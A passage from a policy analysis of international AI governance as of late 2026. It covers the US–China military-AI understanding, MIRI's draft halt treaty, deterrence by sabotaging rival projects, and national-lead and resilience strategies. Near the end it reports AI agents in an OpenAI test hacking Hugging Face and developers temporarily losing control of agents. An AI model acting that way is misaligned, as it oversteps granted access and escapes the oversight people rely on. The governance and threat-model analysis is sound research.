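Bessent gave more detail in a television interview the next day, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described two different rules: that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that they would have to be involved before either side launched a "major military operation". The broader rule would affect air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, since a person may be too slow to approve each shot. The narrower rule would not affect them, and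 both countries would almost certainly follow it without an agreement, because no government wants a machine to start a war.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither rule. In its only sentence on AI, Xi called for both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was one leader's proposal and did not mention armed forces or guardrails. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

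Bessent may be right despite the omission, because China may have accepted the principle and preferred not to publicise it. But an agreement that only one side has described does little to change expectations, because Chinese officers may not know it exists and American officers can't quote it back to them.

On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments have kept talking despite the restrictions, which suggests they can separate accident prevention from rivalry. But the restrictions make limits harder to negotiate. Chips are the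 most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for restraint, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that safety talks were meant to protect an American lead.

Keohane argued that states can exchange concessions more easily when they group issues together, and AI got onto the agenda through the trade talks. But linking AI to trade also carries a risk, because a dispute over one issue can stop progress on the others. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If the current trade truce, which was due to expire in January 2027, broke down, the AI dialogue might end too.

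### The unconfirmed November round

It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the department responsible (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. A week later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The accompanying caption still gave November as the date of the next exchange.

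There was no known announcement of a separate meeting or its results by 5 December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If they missed the date, a scheduling problem would matter little, but a disagreement over what counts as an incident would mean that the channel announced in September had no agreed purpose.

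### The companies' request

In July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They believed that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

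The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their statement contains no limit, date or threshold.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The first 20 people listed are all from American organisations, eight of them from Anthropic.

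Some critics consider the request self-serving, because leading companies would benefit from rules that froze their lead, and a warning that their products may soon improve themselves is also good advertising. Both points are fair, and are reasons not to let the companies design the rules alone. But the signatories asked for tools that could be used to restrain their own employers, and many presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. Whether their companies let outsiders check their work is a better guide to their sincerity.

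Others call the statement naive about China, because it is addressed to the US government and China could take the lead by ignoring a pause. The signatories did not assume that China would cooperate. Verification tools reduce the need for trust, and work on them can begin before anyone knows what China will accept. The objection is stronger against an effort run only by Americans, since China would distrust equipment that its own engineers had not helped design.

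The hardest objection to answer is that the companies could slow down by themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. The reason, according to the game models, is that pausing alone achieves little; in the two-state example, it removed only a tenth of the risk. A joint slowdown by American companies might also violate antitrust law. But companies could do plenty short of stopping. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

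The statement came about two months before the September deal, but it can't have started the talks if the governments were already discussing guardrails in May, as MLex reported. The statement may have made AI risk a more respectable subject in Washington, but there is little evidence so far that the American government has taken up its request.

### Diplomacy and a 3.6-month doubling time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by their time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months.

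| Diplomatic step | Time taken | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the September deal to the Shenzhen meeting | 1.8 months | 1.4 times |
| From the Beijing summit to the Shenzhen meeting | 6.2 months | 3.3 times |
| From one yearly summit to the next | 12 months | 10 times |
| A treaty that takes as long as the Council of Europe's | about 24 months | about 100 times |

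If the trend continued for a year, a horizon of 27 hours would become 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. After two years it would be longer than a working year. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous. Still, if negotiators plan around today's systems, the systems in use will be quite different by the time they finish.

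Leaders can meet quickly enough, but the content of their agreements has changed much more slowly. Trump and Xi planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting in about seven months. Between May and November, the publicly reported agreement went from "shared guardrails" to "minimum guardrails", with a dialogue and an incident channel in between.

A rule that specifies a capability score or an amount of compute needs constant revision. A duty to report any model that copies itself to another country's computers would suit the systems of 2028 as well as those of 2026, because it depends on what the model did and not on how advanced it was. Procedures and duties of this kind are safer when negotiations are slow, provided that somebody is ready to act on a report.

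### Which arrangements changed what people did

Each arrangement should be judged by whether the difference it makes is worth its costs. None comes with figures for this, but some judgements are possible.

| Arrangement | Likely effect on behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing agreed at Bletchley | Testers got earlier access to some models | Probably passes |
| Seoul company commitments | Up to nine new frameworks, mostly weak; a model for later laws | Probably passes |
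| Paris and New Delhi declarations | None visible on frontier risks | Fail on this test |
| Network of institutes | Better methods for joint testing | Probably passes, at small scale |
| Council of Europe convention | Little on frontier AI | Fails for frontier risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Shared evidence; no decision clearly traceable to it | Uncertain |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | More countries take part | Too early to tell |
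| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | No visible change | Uncertain, at very low cost |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None yet | Too early to tell |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | None visible; the two accounts differ | Too early to tell |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | More attention to the problem | Too early to tell |

The most effective arrangements gave a named group a specific task and a deadline, and the least effective were statements of sentiment meant for everyone to share. Even the successes are modest, because they added tests and documents but did not stop anyone from building anything.

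The incident channel could be worth its cost even if it were rarely used. Suppose it costs $20 million a year, a serious cross-border AI incident would cause $50 billion of damage, and a prompt warning would prevent a tenth of that. The channel would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such an incident, followed by a warning that the other side acts on, were above 0.4%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the harm the channel would do if either government relaxed its own monitoring because it expected a warning that never came. A joint exercise in which each side reports an invented incident would test fairly cheaply whether the other side responds.

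## A binding halt, a narrow deal or no agreement

The AI agreements made so far leave open whether governments should limit AI development and, if so, with whom. Proposals range from halting development worldwide to rejecting any international limit. They make different assumptions about how dangerous AI is, how long one country can stay ahead and how well society can defend itself.

### A worldwide halt

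The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It contains no limit that an inspector could check, no penalties and no procedure for deciding when the ban should end.

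*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with such details. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that humans could lose control of AI.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
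| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve and the developer uses only listed methods |
| Operating a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research into better general-purpose training methods or faster AI chips | Monitored or banned |
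| Running existing models | Allowed |

These limits are very tight. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have exceeded the main limit. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be fairly harmless at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After three years of such progress, the same cluster could match the result of that forbidden five-year training run in about ten weeks.

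The draft restricts research for this reason, although Scher and colleagues admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This monitoring might be manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

A council whose first members are the United States and China would run the treaty. It could punish violations with sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. But a special inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of every council member, so either superpower could block an inspection of itself. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering and its ability to threaten the other.

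The treaty has no end date. Any member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it would remain a legitimate target if it later tried to build superintelligence. Finke's proposal would let members leave after four months and keep their chips. A government that had decided to race would hardly surrender its chips first, so MIRI's exit terms would depend on the threat of force too. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which each superpower could permanently shut off the other's clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose building limits into chips, which might need a licence to keep working.

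Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that a mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible and that nobody knows how much training would produce it. They therefore want training to stop well short of the point where it might become dangerous. Waiting would make enforcement harder, because once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to police its use as well as the training of new models.

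They acknowledge that the halt, which might last decades, would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Suppose a 20-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives a year, or 200 million in total. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 2.5 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay lost. If the halt removed half the risk, it would meet that threshold at a 5% risk, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. At 16%, the mean estimate, it would save more than three times as many lives as the delay lost. Counting future generations would make the case for the halt much stronger. Progress with specialised medical AI, which the draft allows, would also strengthen it.

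The case for the halt therefore depends heavily on how large the risk is and whether the treaty would reduce it. The halt also needs two governments that take the risk seriously. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet and suggest reaching the full treaty in four stages.

### A narrow deal between the United States and China

The early stages of MIRI's plan amount to a narrow deal. The United States and China would notify each other before very large training runs. They would also exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, the hardware those systems use and the location of their data centres.

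The two governments could also limit a single activity, such as using AI systems to improve their successors without human direction. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt such work. He also calls for licences, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A two-country deal could halt the activity where most of it happens and leave the rest to national law.

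Compared with a worldwide halt, a narrow deal would have fewer members to satisfy, expose fewer secrets and give up fewer benefits. It would also let the leader slow down without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The deal would work only while other countries stayed behind. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. Catching up might take longer because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese, so a limit on Chinese developers would also slow the development of models that third countries build on.

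French president Emmanuel Macron proposed at the United Nations in September 2026 that countries pool money and compute to build an open frontier model of their own, so that they would not depend on the great powers (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). If such a project succeeded while the United States and China were holding back under an agreement, it could undo that agreement.

A narrow deal must also cover the activity that causes the danger. A ban on automated AI research would do little about a model that became dangerous through ordinary training. Inspectors could soon count chips, but it would take several years of technical work before they could reliably tell what the chips were doing. A first deal would therefore have to rely mostly on advance notice, inventories and physical access.

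### A club of allies

Governments that doubt China will cooperate could first coordinate with their allies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, deny its rivals key resources and share the benefits with countries that support it. He hoped that even the coalition's rivals would eventually be better off joining it.

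An AI club could resemble the climate clubs Nordhaus proposed, but with access to chips and models as the reward. Members would have to follow safety rules and keep chips from reaching outsiders. The club would have considerable power because American companies design most advanced chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

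Some countries and companies accept conditions in return for technology. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei as it deepened its partnership with American firms. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a broader scheme that capped chip sales to most countries and gave larger allowances to buyers that met American security standards. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before its main rules took effect, so nobody knows how many governments would have complied.

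The United States leads a supply-chain partnership called Pax Silica. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that at the partnership's second summit, in June 2026, an American official presented a declaration urging governments to treat AI as an opportunity instead of concentrating on restrictions. Pax Silica could give its members the benefits of a club, but the United States does not want to attach safety rules to those benefits.

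Other countries want the rules but control few of the rewards. In September, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory tests and a possible international oversight body. A club that included the Netherlands would have some leverage through ASML, but ASML's machines contain American technology, so the United States could obstruct their use as a reward.

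Open-weight models also make membership less valuable by shortening the head start that members get. Suppose a country would gain $8 billion from having the best models a year before everyone else, while the club's rules would cost it $4 billion. It would join for a head start of more than six months, but not for one of three months, which would be worth only $2 billion. Access to chips would then have to make up the other $2 billion.

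A club would not get China, its main rival, to agree to anything. It could slow China by withholding chips, but China might race harder in response and distrust later offers of a joint limit.

### Why the US government opposes global rules

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the Justice Department would watch it closely. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI with those about climate change.

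His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the argument more fully to the UN Security Council. He saw no grounds for pausing the technology or restricting it through new global bodies, and thought countries should write their own rules. He said international dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

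Much of this is reasonable. A global regulator might be slow, and it could let governments that build no frontier AI hold back those that do. National rules are also easier to correct. But American prosecutors have little power over a developer in China, and punishing a developer afterwards is no help if nobody recovers from the catastrophe. The objection to a global body does not apply to a deal between two countries. Kratsios's view that there are no grounds for a pause would not rule out such a deal if it were limited to advance notice and reports.

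Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But China gives up little by supporting oversight while American opposition makes a strong UN regime unlikely, so its stance is weak evidence of what it would accept in a binding agreement.

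### Keeping a national lead

A country that is far enough ahead can impose its own safety rules without fearing that a rival will overtake it. It would not need foreign inspectors, and its voters could change the rules. Scher and Thiergart accept that this might make an agreement unnecessary for a while. The strategy requires a long lead, security good enough to protect it, and a government or company willing to use it to improve safety.

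Estimates of the lead depend on what they compare.

| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, and best public closed models, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight and leading models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models, assumed by Finke in 2026 | About 7 months |

The first figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (2026), and the second from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Raschka used benchmark scores, which may miss weaknesses that appear in everyday use. Companies also have stronger, unreleased models. For example, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that OpenAI credited an internal version of its then-unreleased Astra model with advances on ten major mathematical problems. The public figures could therefore understate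 the gap between the two countries' best systems.

If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month lead lets the leader's AI complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's, and a seven-month lead about 3.8 times as long. Such a lead is commercially useful, but it leaves little time to work on a safety problem that takes years to solve.

#### How well export controls have worked

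The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have caused real difficulties. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chip shipments, not money. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, though it would probably have led even without the controls.

Smuggling has weakened export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled. If those made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, smuggling had increased the total by half. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, 50% more compute is equivalent to about four months of progress. Stopping all the smuggling might have lengthened the US lead noticeably, if Chinese developers used the extra chips for training.

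American prosecutors have broken up some smuggling networks. In December 2025 they announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that traffickers had exported or tried to export. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a 25% cut for the government. Policy has changed so often that it is hard to estimate what consistent controls could have achieved.

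By the same calculation, having seven times as much compute should give a lead of about 21 months, far more than the measured one. The measured lead may be smaller partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei called in July for tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios. But these controls would not stop the theft of a finished model, which could eliminate the lead overnight. Most companies have disclosed little about how they would prevent such a theft.

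Controls may also become less effective over time, since they give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips and improve them. The United States would then have less to withhold in a later negotiation.

#### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

There is some evidence that OpenAI has cut back on safety work. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. But in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving some testers only days to examine its new models. OpenAI also promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share.

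OpenAI was competing mainly with other American companies, so a national lead did not remove the pressure on it. A government could remove some of that pressure by requiring all its developers to spend the same time on testing. The Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that a government would slow down voluntarily. Allied intelligence had concluded by the end of 1944 that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left because of that conclusion.

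It is also hard for a country to use the same lead for safety work twice. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and each new generation of models needs four months of extra safety work. The United States would be three months ahead after the first generation and one month behind after the second, unless China also slowed down. China might well slow down if it depends heavily on American discoveries, as the follower does in Gan's scenario. That would make the strategy more workable, but the leader would still have only limited time for safety work.

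### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival gained control of superintelligence. A threatened state could spy on the rival's project, sabotage it secretly, attack its power supply or, in the end, bomb its data centres. If every bid for dominance would provoke this response, nobody would gain by making one.

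*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that relations between the great powers are already described by Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states are deterred from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage their projects. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that governments clarify which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities and reveal enough about these sites to prevent mistaken attacks. States could continue developing ordinary AI, and deterrence would require little trust.

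But a state has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Suppose 5% of large projects are close to superintelligence and intelligence agencies classify any project correctly 90% of the time. Only about a third of the projects they flag would really be close, so most attacks on flagged projects would hit the wrong target. Recognising a dangerous project might be even harder if the decisive advance were a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect.

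A state that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until an attack has happened, but a state that threatens to attack another country to stop it from building superintelligence must act on a forecast. It would also be attacking a country that might have nuclear weapons.

Attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme suggest that sabotage delays a project more easily than it ends one. A cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. AI projects may recover faster, because developers can store copies of a model far from the data centre that trained it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

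Deterrence may discourage an openly declared bid for superintelligence, but it protects poorly against a secret project or an accident. It would work better if the two sides agreed on warning signs and let inspectors investigate them. A narrow deal could therefore make the threats less dangerous, and the MIRI draft combines inspections with threats for much the same reason.

### Relying on national rules and resilience

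In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. For example, AI might find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences that doesn't rely on controlling who has the models, and consider resilience the most neglected of these defences.

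Resilience means that society can withstand harm and recover from it. A country could repair vulnerable software, improve its detection of new diseases or keep essential services running during a cyberattack. It could do so without any foreign government's consent, and the measures would work whether an attacker used an American or a Chinese model. They would still be useful if forecasts of superintelligence proved wrong, whereas a halt would have given up benefits unnecessarily.

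This approach assumes that most harms will develop slowly enough, or stay limited enough, for defenders to respond. That assumption has some support. In a test of open-ended AI research that Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by frontier AI agents. If AI still struggles with such research, sudden self-improvement may be further away than its success on tasks with checkable answers suggests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming independent agents.

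The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders some time. If companies give security teams their best models as soon as the models are ready, Epoch AI's estimate implies that the teams would have six or seven months to fix weaknesses before attackers could download a similarly capable model. A software company might manage that, but a hospital that takes a year to replace its systems would be exposed for the remaining five or six months.

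Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up. Biological weapons, for instance, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Recent incidents also weaken the argument that slow adoption will limit harm. Aguirre notes that in the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents could cause trouble without any business adopting them. But the incident did not become a catastrophe, so it is also evidence that society can absorb some failures.

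Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so resilience need not rule out an agreement. Resilience could replace an agreement if the worst plausible harm were recoverable, but not if a single failure might cause people to lose control permanently.

### Facts that would change the choice

Governments can look for evidence on several of these assumptions before they choose.

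| Question | An agreement on limits would be unnecessary if | Going without one would be untenable if |
|---|---|---|
| Can people control more capable systems? | Control methods kept working as AI improved, even in adversarial tests | AI systems repeatedly escaped control and developers could not fix the cause |
| Is the lead long enough? | It exceeded the time that safety work needs, generation after generation | A rival was close behind and neither side could slow down safely alone |
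| Does the leader use its lead? | Law required enough testing and developers complied | Companies or governments skipped tests to stay ahead |
| Can defenders keep up? | They could fix weaknesses before dangerous tools spread | One attack or accident could cause irreversible harm |

None of the answers in the middle column would be enough on its own. A long lead helps little if the leader doesn't use it to improve safety, and strict testing at home does not stop a reckless project abroad. Even if the United States and China both tested carefully, a third developer could still cause the catastrophe unless defences could contain it.

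As of December 2026, a lead of three to seven months is a weak reason to go without an agreement, particularly if safety work takes years. The evidence on control is less settled, because the incidents of 2026 show that developers can lose control of an agent for a time, but not that they would be unable to regain control of a much more capable one. A government that expects safety research to solve the control problem within months could reasonably rely on its lead and on domestic rules, but if it expects the research to take years, it would need its rivals to slow down as well.
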